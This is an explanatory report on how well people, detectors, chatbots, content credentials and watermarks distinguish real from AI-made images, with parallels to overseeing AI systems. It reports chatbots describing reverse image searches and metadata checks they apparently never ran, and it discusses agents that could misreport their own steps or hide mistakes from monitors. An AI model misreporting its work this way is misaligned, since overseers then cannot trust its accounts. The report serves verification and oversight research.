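### Do people miss more fakes when fakes are rare?

In most of these experiments, half of the items are fake. Josephs and colleagues also ran a version in which only 20% were fake. The share of deepfakes that people caught fell from 73.3% to 54.8%, the largest drop in any of their conditions.

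Participants' sensitivity did not change reliably, but they had become less willing to say "fake", which also means fewer false alarms. With unchanged sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would fall from 28% to about 13%, and overall accuracy would be about 80%, compared with about 72% under their old standard. They therefore made fewer mistakes in total, even though they missed more fakes. To minimise total mistakes, they would have had to say "fake" even less often, catching only about 30% of the fakes.

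Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it best from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that the average is somewhat inflated, but the direction of the effect was very consistent.

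Expertise did not reliably reduce the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The specialists missed a much higher share of these cancers than six radiologists who later reviewed the same 100 scans in one session, where half the cases had cancer. The six radiologists presumably knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful, but this is still unusually good evidence from real work.

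In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on checking faces against identity documents, people made more errors on whichever kind of item was rarer. A picture desk that sees very few fakes might therefore become too trusting, while fact-checkers, who mostly examine claims they already suspect, might become too ready to reject authentic material.

The shift may be smaller among picture editors than in the laboratory, because editors rarely find out that they wrongly rejected a photograph. Participants in Josephs and colleagues' experiment learned after every item whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift with such feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the shift can even reverse, so that they put more borderline items into a category as it becomes rare.

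Someone overseeing an AI system that is right 98% of the time also has to catch rare errors, and may or may not find out which ones they missed. None of these studies measured the prevalence effect in professional fact-checkers.

### What laboratory clips leave out

Participants in detection experiments usually know that some of the items are fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched a deepfake in a more natural setting, with no warning, were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who watched only real videos. Other participants were told that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, but only 21.6% of them correctly picked out the one fake and nothing else. A verifier who already suspects a clip is in the same position as the participants who were warned, but a busy editor choosing from agency pictures may be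 in the position of those who weren't.

Researchers also choose which fakes to show, and this partly determines the accuracy figures. Xue and colleagues screened theirs for realism. Josephs and colleagues dropped fakes with glaring flaws and those that nobody could have told from the original. These choices are sensible, but newsrooms see a different selection of fakes, because people share the ones they find convincing or useful.

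"Real" also has a narrower meaning in these experiments. A participant would be right to call the recycled photograph of a supposed evacuation flight from Kabul real, because somebody took it with a camera, but a journalist would still be wrong to publish it with that caption. Much of a verifier's work concerns false captions like this one, and none of these experiments measures it.

Newsroom evidence comes with an account, a caption, a time and often a person to contact. A verifier who follows these up, as in the Harwick example, might do much better than any participant in these experiments. But trusting the source can also make her do worse, as it probably did for the editors who trusted the agencies supplying SalamPix's pictures.

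## Tests of detection tools and of journalists who use them

A verifier who can't tell whether a picture is real can upload it to a detector and get a score within seconds. How much the score helps depends on how often the detector is wrong and what the verifier does in those cases.

### How a detector arrives at a score

To build an image detector, developers train a neural network on a large collection of images that they know to be authentic or AI-made. The network reduces each image to a long list of numbers and combines them into one score, usually between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network until it gives mostly high scores to AI-made images and mostly low scores to authentic ones. Nobody specifies what counts as a sign of AI, so the network may rely on faint regularities in texture or noise that people can't see. Some video detectors also look for unnatural body movements or violations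 of the laws of physics, according to CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide by the Tow Center at Columbia University.

The tool flags anything scoring above a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more fakes through, as happens when a person becomes less suspicious.

If half of a detector's training images were fake, its scores reflect that mixture. In a stream of pictures where one in 1,000 is fake, most of those scoring 0.9 could be authentic, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the picture is fake.

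The traces that detectors rely on are also easily lost. Social media platforms usually shrink and compress pictures, which discards fine detail. A screenshot resamples the pixels and may add a caption or part of an app. These changes can remove the traces from a fake or make an authentic photograph look oddly smooth. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, describes a deepfake that showed a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking straight to the camera with clear sound. Detectors are very accurate in such conditions, but most manipulated clips online don't meet them.

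Detectors can also fail on the output of new generators, which may leave traces absent from the detectors' training data. The CJR guide cites a 2023 review that found audio detectors performed much worse on recordings unlike those they were trained on. GIJN, the investigative journalists' network, notes that a tool that can spot AI-generated images may still miss a face swap in a video. Forgers can also smooth textures or change the lighting to evade detectors.

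(Watermark readers work differently, by looking for a signal that the generator planted, but they can raise false alarms too: Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's flagged five apparently real images.)

### Authentic photographs of a war

Most accuracy figures that companies advertise combine fakes and real pictures. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, assessed the two separately in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). The researchers started with 15 authentic images of the war between the US and Iran, from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth. They had AI tools make two further versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background and one with a changed meaning, for example with a missile hitting a ship. They then submitted all 45 images to five commercial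 detectors and counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

| Detector | Authentic images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Hive | None | 27% | 9 or 11 of 15 |
| Sightengine | None | 27% | 5 of 15 (33%) |

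(The audit gives Hive's result both as nine images and as 73.33%, which would be 11.)

Together the five tools made 75 judgements of authentic images and got 10 wrong, or 13.33%. The two tools with no false alarms also missed more of the heavily altered pictures than the others did. Stricter thresholds could be the main reason, although AI or Not did well on both measures. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images and that other models can flag lighter edits.

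As with the Kensington Palace photograph, whether it is a mistake to flag a picture lightly edited with AI depends on what the flag is taken to show. An AI tool did alter some of the pixels in such a picture, and a news agency with strict rules might refuse it. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the flag that the event never happened.

Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools. A detector that wrongly flags one authentic picture in ten would still get all 15 right about 21% of the time. Hive's clean record offers little reassurance, because X users had already cited a Hive score of 96.9% as proof that an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated. He had posted it to counter rumours of his death. Blachez and colleagues think a filter that blurred the background probably set off the detector.

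The photographs also came from a single war. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can mislead the tool, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. The false-alarm rate could be much lower for agency pictures of football matches or press conferences. NewsGuard used each company's free or cheapest version. Every altered picture started as a real photograph, so the audit doesn't measure how well the tools recognise images that AI made from scratch.

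Several of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed compare results from multiple tools. In this audit, at least one tool's result differed from the rest on 35 of the 45 images. Someone who checked the 15 authentic images with all five tools would have gotten at least one false alarm on six to ten of them.

### Fakes that had already circulated

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on real-life fakes. They followed news events, fact-checks and social media posts to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had shared online. Each came with evidence of how it was made, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. They added 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 systems: ten conventional detectors, six chatbot-like models specialised in forensics, and eight general-purpose AI models that can read images.

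| Type of system | Fakes caught | Authentic photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors (average) | 28% | 12% |
| Specialised forensic models (average) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 52% | 6% |
| Best overall, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60% | 1.6% |

These results are far worse than detectors' results on older test collections. One detector averaged 95% on eight other collections, where guessing would score 50%, but it scored about 61% on this one because it caught only 23% of the fakes. Different systems also missed the same images. For 37% of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the 24 systems labeled the image "real".

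Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original and edited versions of 20 pictures, and for 17 of them most systems accepted both versions as authentic. One edited picture, submitted as evidence that somebody had cleared a fire hazard, was a real photograph of a shopfront with two parked vehicles removed. Almost all of the picture was unaltered, and none of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edit.

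General-purpose models probably did better partly because they use what surrounds a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts down to the image alone, conventional detectors improved by 5 percentage points on average, while the share of fakes that general-purpose models caught fell by 13 points. That share fell by about 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's visible watermark, and text describing the claim. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign survived the fire. Using such information is closer to fact-checking than to measuring pixel noise, and it fails in similar cases, such as a new event that nobody has written about.

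Fewer than half of the pairings of a conventional detector with a general-purpose model beat the general-purpose model alone. Pairing can catch more fakes, and a conventional detector called B-Free caught 79 that Gemini missed. But flagging a picture whenever either member of a pair flags it also combines both members' false alarms.

The collection includes only documented fakes, so it leaves out any that fooled everyone. Some models may also have been trained on the images, or on articles debunking them, which would inflate their scores. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it low, and gave them no web search. The test did not include the commercial tools in NewsGuard's audit.

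These figures are poor, but people are not necessarily better. The University of Florida (2026) reports a study in which thousands of participants and several algorithms judged the same faces. The algorithms appeared to do better on still images, and people did better on video.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many people ask a chatbot instead of using a dedicated detector. In 2025 the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by agency photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. Every chatbot also wrongly identified at least one photograph as AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six.

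The chatbots' method explains many of these errors. They mostly turned the picture into a description and searched for the words, whereas a reverse image search compares the picture itself with other pictures. One chatbot mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine because both fitted a description of a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia for one in Venice because of a "Venice Beach" T-shirt.

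A hurried verifier might find an AI tool's accounts of checks it never ran harder to deal with than its wrong answers. Given a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake, Microsoft's Copilot reported metadata analysis, three reverse image searches and a shadow calculation, and concluded that the picture showed a cathedral in Moscow. GPT-5 cited the lack of a match in a "thorough reverse search" as a reason to reject a real Reuters photograph from Gaza. An overseer reading an AI system's summary of its own work has the same problem, because a list of checks is persuasive whether or not the system ran them.

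Chatbots also mistake fake images for real ones, including fakes made with their own companies' image generators. Google's AI mode told users that a picture of Elizaldy Co, a fugitive Philippine politician, was authentic, AFP reports in Tuoi Tre News' *AI's blind spot* (2025). AFP's fact-checkers traced the picture to a web developer who had made it with Google's image generator. Gemini and Copilot also judged a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Kashmir to be authentic. A chatbot has no special way to identify images from its maker's generator unless the company provides one.

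From February 2026, Full Fact routinely asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images themselves. Both objections are reasonable, although a member of the public might well paste in a link.

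Full Fact also repeated its questions after publication, and several wrong answers became right, often with a citation to Full Fact's own article. A chatbot may therefore be most reliable about pictures that a person has already checked. It has no fact-check to draw on when a newsroom asks about an hour-old image, and if the newsroom asks a week later, it may mistake a repeated fact-check for independent confirmation.

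Comparing the 2025 tests with *WildAIGC-Bench* suggests that general-purpose models now wrongly reject far fewer real photographs. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, flagged under 2% of them as fake. But it missed about 60% of the fakes when the surrounding post was cropped out.

### Journalists with a detector that could be wrong

None of these tests shows what journalists do with a detector's verdict. Andrea Hickerson, Saniat Sohrawardi, Matthew Wright and Kelly Wu were building DeFake, a detector meant only for journalists, and wanted to know what would happen when it made mistakes. In *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), they took 24 American journalists through invented breaking-news stories modeled on the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a game master describes a situation, the player chooses an action, and the game master says what happens next.

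The reporter Scott Morgan played an early version and described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. In the scenario, a colleague shows him a post from Elon Musk's verified account, with a video attached, announcing that Musk is leaving Tesla. Morgan gets no help from Tesla's front office, and a contact at the company knows nothing about the departure. The supposed successor's account has posted only once. As the post spreads, Morgan can publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. He publishes no story but tells followers that the claim is unverified. Morgan then learns that someone had hacked Musk's account.

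The journalists in the full study mostly began with familiar methods, such as calling established sources. They turned to the detector after hitting obstacles, such as running out of time. They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political impact. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* reports that a few journalists relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

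It is a mistake to stop investigating because the tool and the journalist agree. Morgan's later scenarios show how easily this could happen. DeFake indicated that two videos were probably fake, and he already felt that the circumstances were off. He was right both times, but his experience would have been much the same if the videos had been real.

Journalists also over-relied on the detector when other checks were inconclusive, according to CJR. In those cases the detector's result is nearly the only evidence left, and the usual methods have already failed on the video. When the detector contradicted a journalist's other checks, it often left them more uncertain. Some doubted steps they had already completed or became suspicious of other characters in the story. A wrong verdict could therefore weaken good evidence from elsewhere even when the journalist didn't accept it.

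Sohrawardi later ran the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh as well. In both countries, journalists used the tool differently depending on time pressure, the impact of the story and whether they had explicit suspicions about a video. He found both automation bias and confirmation bias among them. This is some of the most direct evidence that the two biases affect professional verifiers, and there was almost none in the published newsroom corrections. However, the exercise doesn't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the tool. A journalist who opens the detector because time is short has usually done fewer other checks, so a bad decision could result from the missing checks or from the tool.

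All 24 Americans had access to the detector, so the study can't show how they would have decided without it. The players also expected fakes, as people in most detection experiments do. The researchers were testing their own product yet concluded that developers should be cautious about releasing such tools, which counts in the study's favour.

Wright has since recommended, in the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), that journalists consider the context, look for other sources and recordings, and ask the person shown before analysing the file. Like DW's policy, this approach reserves detection tools for the hard cases, where over-reliance on them was one of the problems.

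### What people do when they know the error rate

One possible remedy is to tell users how often a detector is wrong. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 390 American members of the public. Each person judged 32 faces with help from one supposed detector and 32 with another. The researchers described one as wrongly flagging 3% of real images and the other 30%.

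In fact there was no detector. The verdicts were right half the time for both real and synthetic faces, whichever description people had read, so people could have ignored them without losing any useful information.

The detectors' verdicts were random, but they still influenced participants. In the group that had read nothing about the harms of deepfakes, participants followed 59% of "synthetic" verdicts from the supposedly accurate detector and 53% from the supposedly inaccurate one. They followed 67% and 74% of the "real" verdicts, respectively. Participants therefore called a face real about 67% of the time when the supposedly accurate detector did, and about 41% of the time when it called the face synthetic, a difference of 26 percentage points.

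The warning about false alarms therefore made people slightly less willing to accept a flag and more willing to accept an all-clear. The second effect is somewhat reasonable, since a detector that flags too readily might miss fewer fakes, but nobody had told participants anything about misses.

Another group first read about kidnapping scams and bullying that used synthetic images. They followed the "synthetic" verdicts of the supposedly worse detector more often than those of the better one (63% versus 57%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a high risk may prefer an over-cautious system. This explanation is doubtful because reading about the harms did not measurably raise these participants' sense of risk.

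Average trust in both detectors was below the midpoint of the scale, at 3.6 and 3.75 out of 7. Evidently, people can be swayed by a tool they distrust. The effect may differ in size for journalists, who have more to lose and more ways to check.

### A detector on 140,000 images a day

Running all of DW's roughly 140,000 daily agency images through a detector looks like an obvious way to check them. The calculation below shows what might happen, on three assumptions:

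- One image in 1,000 is fake. This is a guess, since nobody knows the real share.
- The detector catches 90% of fakes, which is generous given the results on fakes found in circulation.
- It wrongly flags 13.33% of authentic images, the combined rate from NewsGuard's audit. Five tools and 15 war photographs produced that figure, and ordinary agency pictures might do better.

There would then be 140 fakes, and the detector would flag 126 of them and miss 14. It would also flag 13.33% of the 139,860 authentic images, or about 18,600.

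$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{126}{126 + 18{,}648} \approx 0.7\%$$

About one flag in 149 would be correct. Spending thirty seconds on each flag would take 156 hours a day, or about 20 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing everything would take 146 people, but even 20 is more than a newsroom is likely to assign to the job.

| Setting | True flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
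|---|---|---|---|
| DW's images, assumptions above | 126 | about 18,600 | 0.7% |
| DW's images, Gemini-3.8-Flash's rates in *WildAIGC-Bench* | 84 | about 2,200 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 AI-written drafts, 2% of them wrong | 18 | about 131 | 12% |
| 1,000 suspicious items, half of them fake | 450 | about 67 | 87% |

The last two rows use the same 90% and 13.33% as the first. A detector that is nearly useless on the agency feed can be quite informative to a fact-checker who uploads only pictures that already look suspicious. This may be why users of the same tool disagree about its value.

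If a detector caught 90% of fakes, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for even half of its flags on DW's feed to be correct. The lowest rate that Yu and colleagues measured was 1.4%. Their collection also had too few authentic photographs (638) to confirm a rate as low as 0.09%. A detector that accepted all of them might still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.5%, which would mean about 650 false flags a day at DW.

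A website that scanned only the pictures it planned to publish, say 200 a day, would get about 27 false flags, which someone could look at in 15 minutes. The flags would be no more trustworthy, and a correct one would appear only every five or six days. If blur and harsh light set off the detector, it will mostly delay pictures from wars and disasters, which are often urgent and whose photographers may be hard to reach.

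### Automated warnings for an overseer

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer whose software warns her about an AI system's drafts or actions. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, about one warning in eight would be correct at the rates used above. If the software looks for something much rarer, such as an agent deliberately hiding a mistake, nearly every warning could be false. The prevalence effect suggests that she would then gradually start dismissing warnings without reading them.

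Each warning therefore needs a check that takes little effort and uses different evidence from the monitor's. A second monitor adds little if it misses the same cases, as the shared misses in *WildAIGC-Bench* show. Where no such check exists, the overseer may have only the score and her first impression to go on, like the journalists whose other checks had failed.

The absence of a warning is harder to handle than a warning because it doesn't prompt a decision. In the DW example, an unflagged image has about a one in 8,700 chance of being fake, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan, so a clean scan is some evidence that the image is real. But that figure is an average over the whole feed. The systems accepted one small edit, which removed two vehicles from a shopfront, almost as readily as the original. For edits like that, a clean scan barely lowers the chance that the image is fake.

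## Tests of provenance records and watermarks

Detectors estimate an item's origin from traces in the item. Cameras and AI tools can instead record the origin when they create the file, either in a signed record attached to it or in a watermark hidden in the content. A record or watermark that survives can greatly reduce a verifier's guesswork, but many files never have one, and others lose it before reaching a newsroom.

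### How content credentials work

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its records are known as content credentials. Suppose the woman on the flooded platform at Harwick had used a camera that supports them:

1. When she takes the picture, the camera notes the time, the camera model and perhaps the location.
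2. The camera computes a hash of the image, puts it in a record with those details, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the manufacturer.
3. She crops the picture in editing software that supports the standard. The software adds the crop to the history and signs the new version.
4. A verifier opens the file in a validator, a program that recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether it trusts whoever issued the certificates.

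If a forger then adds a body to the tracks using software that ignores the standard, the hash will no longer match and the validator should report a problem. The forger can avoid this by deleting the record, which leaves a picture with no credentials, like most pictures online.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the record, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a deepfake displayed on a sharp enough monitor. SalamPix could have signed its fakes too, and the signatures would have shown only that the pictures came from SalamPix.

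Credentials could be more useful against recycled pictures. A signed date of 2013 would immediately disprove a caption saying the picture showed Kabul in 2021, provided the circulating copy still had its record.

Even the narrower guarantee has gaps. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the C2PA specifications and tested widely used validators. They found several ways to mislead someone who relies on a valid result:

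- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- The standard lets a camera leave some data unprotected for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone did this with location, so the researchers could insert false coordinates, which a validator then displayed.
- Validators do not have to check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate.
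- Two validators can give opposite verdicts on the same file.

The weaknesses in time and place matter most to journalists, because "when" and "where" are two of the questions First Draft teaches them to ask. Credentials can also expire. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A verifier who treats every failed check as a sign of tampering would wrongly reject that image.

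Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including journalism. They show that certain forgeries are possible, not that they are common. A journalist who treats a valid record as one piece of evidence, and still calls the photographer, faces little risk if the record is forged. The risk is greater for a picture desk that skips its other checks when a picture is signed.

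### The flying pug that Nikon's camera signed

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. By late September, the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

He used the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines frames into one picture. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he converted the AI image into Nikon's raw file format using a second camera without a signing feature. The signing camera then produced an exact digital copy of the pug image and signed it as a photo it had taken. The signature was mathematically valid, but the camera's sensor had never captured the image.

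Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect those already installed. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking a certificate cannot separate the pug image from authentic photographs signed with the same certificate. ANP had a similar problem when it removed all of SalamPix's pictures.

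Revocation also works only if validators check for it. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted Horshack's images. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November. Months later, they checked one of the camera's signed AI images. Adobe's validator marked the signature valid and another marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Nikon had still not restored the service by early 2026, according to *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni.

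### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content, so deleting the attached record does not remove it. Google's SynthID is the best-documented watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses two neural networks. After an image is generated, an encoder slightly changes its pixels in a pattern that people should not notice, and a decoder later checks for that pattern. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

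A watermark can also contain a short message, called a payload, which could identify the model that made the image. A longer message is harder to hide and easier to damage, so developers must balance its length against picture quality and how well the mark survives compression or cropping. Forgers may try to remove a watermark or copy one onto an authentic photograph. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

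Watermark readers can have far fewer false alarms than ordinary detectors. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking methods at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At roughly that rate, half of the flags on DW's image feed would be correct if every fake carried the watermark. If only a third did, fewer than a quarter would be correct, and the watermark reader would miss most of the fakes.

Reuters tested how well a different watermark, Meta's Content Seal, survives ordinary use. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*, Reuters made 40 images with Meta's generator, and Meta's detector recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 55%. Meta replied that the detector was still a preview. The test covered only one generator and 40 images, so it doesn't show how other watermarks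 would do, but people often crop pictures without meaning to hide anything.

The two methods can support each other. A watermark holds little information, but it may survive a screenshot and can then point to a fuller signed record stored elsewhere. If the watermark and the record do not match, the verifier has a specific reason to investigate.

### Whether the records reach anyone

*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator had found labels on 169 of 516 posts in its first audit, in October 2025,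 and every platform except Instagram had improved by March 2026.

Some failures happen because companies write and read different records. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, explains in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that Google and OpenAI declare AI content in a C2PA record, whereas Meta uses ordinary photo metadata. Instagram seems to read only the photo metadata and LinkedIn only the C2PA record. A picture made with Google's tool could therefore go unlabelled on Instagram even though both companies' labelling systems worked.

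Verifiers can also use a detector from the company that made the generator, if there is one. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for these tools at 13 companies, and Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every test image made with its own generator. A verifier who doesn't know which generator to suspect may have to try every detector.

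There is no comparable measure of how many new camera photographs carry credentials. Leica sold the first consumer camera with them, the M11-P, in October 2023. In February 2026 Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a research programme on data integrity, wrote for Poynter (2026) that Sony and Leica offered credentials on a limited number of models. Few devices or platforms had fully integrated any credential standard.

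Rose hopes that once provenance records become normal, their absence will make people suspicious. How suspicious people should be depends on how many authentic pictures still carry a record when someone checks them. Suppose 10% of incoming pictures are fake and none of the fakes carry a valid record. If 5% of authentic pictures carry one, a picture without a record is about 10.5% likely to be fake, barely more than before the check. If 95% of authentic pictures carry one, the figure rises to 69%.

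The second world would be better for verifiers but harder on people whose authentic footage lacks a record. They might have old phones, or might have deleted the record because it could identify them. A newsroom that rejected all such footage would be wrong about 31% of the time, even with 95% adoption.

### What European law now requires

The EU's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market then had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that grace period has now ended. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* distinguishes two duties, for different parties:

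- Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text, and make the output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated.
- Deployers, meaning those who use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform people on matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed it or it is under editorial control.

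Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A hidden watermark does not satisfy the deployer's duty, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools. The reviewer's exemption requires someone with relevant knowledge to actually examine the substance, so a spelling check isn't enough.

The law has several gaps that affect verifiers. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional purposes has no duty to label it, and material made before August needs no label. Forgers can ignore the rules or use tools from makers who ignore them. The mark may also carry very little information. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) do not require providers to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. Detectors must show whether content is "AI-generated or manipulated", and the difference between those two can matter a great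 deal to a journalist.

### An AI watermark on a real family photograph

On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, posted a photograph on X of himself watching a football game with his father. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, ran it through OpenAI's verification tool, which found a watermark from SynthID, a Google system that OpenAI also uses. The result seemed to show that AI had invented the scene.

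The next day Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family photos visible in the room, and he posted a version with those photos blocked out instead. He added that a vent in the room really looked that way, presumably because people had taken it for an AI mistake. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool found no watermark in the second version. Hive's detector also rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

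If Khanna's account is right, the watermark reader was correct, because the watermark records that an OpenAI tool processed the file. The EBU, the association of European public-service broadcasters, likewise describes SynthID as a mark on content that AI has generated or altered. As with the lightly edited pictures in NewsGuard's audit, it would be a mistake to conclude that the scene never happened, and a more accurate watermark reader would not prevent that mistake.

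The evidence for Khanna's account is good but not conclusive. The blurring explanation comes from Khanna himself. A picture without an OpenAI watermark could still have come from another company's generator, or from an OpenAI one with the mark removed, and Hive missed several heavily altered pictures in NewsGuard's audit. Comparing the two versions is more useful, because they should show the same room except where the family photos were. A verifier who still had doubts could ask for the original file from the phone.

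Unlike a watermark that only marks AI involvement, a content credential could have distinguished the two possibilities from the start by listing a camera photograph followed by an edit, if it had survived the upload. Cases like this will probably become more common as people use AI for small edits. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines exempt edits such as noise reduction and minor colour changes, but require a mark for removing an object or altering a face. A real photograph with a stranger removed from the background would then carry the same kind of mark as an invented one.

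Watermarked text has the same ambiguity. Anthropic has begun to watermark what its model Claude writes, and *A flag is not a verdict* quotes the company's documentation as saying that marked text "may have been processed by" the model. The watermark is the same whether Claude drafted a sentence from scratch or suggested it as a correction that somebody accepted.

### Provenance for an AI system's answer

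An overseer already knows that AI wrote the answer, so she learns nothing new from a watermark. She needs to know what the answer is based on, and European marking rules don't help much with that. The guidelines exempt source code and an agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests, because the marks are meant to help people recognise synthetic content. The records useful to her are cited sources she can open, logs of what the system did, and the data and code behind any calculation.

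Suppose she asks an agent whether Harwick station floods more often than it used to. It answers that there were 42 floods in the past ten years and 30 in the ten before, an increase of 40%, and cites the rail operator's incident table. She opens the table and sees that it covers the right station and years. She reruns the agent's code on the agent's cleaned data and gets the same counts.

According to the log, the agent deleted nine rows as duplicates before it counted. She looks them up and finds separate floods on consecutive days, all in the earlier decade. The correct figures are 42 and 39, an increase of about 8%. The source was real and the code ran correctly, but rerunning it on the cleaned data only repeated the mistake. She would have found the problem sooner by first counting the floods in the operator's original table herself.

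The log is useful because the software that runs the agent's tools recorded each download and deletion automatically. If the agent had written its own list of steps afterwards, it might have omitted the deletion or included a check that never took place, as Copilot's account of three reverse image searches apparently did. The agent should also be unable to edit the log. A hash stored elsewhere can show whether anyone has changed the log, but not whether the software recorded everything.

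#### Why an explanation from the same system adds little

A citation points to evidence, but until someone follows it, it is only more text from the system that wrote the answer. A model that gets a court ruling wrong can also write a convincing but false reference for it, because the same gap in its information may produce both errors. A model's explanation may also fit its answer whether or not the answer is right, and may not describe how the model reached it.

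Suppose, with invented figures, that a system answers 90% of questions correctly. It gives a plausible explanation for 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An overseer who reads a plausible explanation should raise her estimate that the answer is correct only slightly, from 90% to about 90.5%, because wrong answers come with plausible explanations almost as often as correct ones do.

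Suppose instead that she opens the cited source, and that sources support 95% of the correct answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. If the source supports the answer, her estimate that the answer is correct should rise to about 97.7%. The source is stronger evidence because somebody else produced it, so it is less likely to repeat the system's mistake. It would be weaker evidence if its author had relied on the same AI system, or if she read only the system's summary of it.

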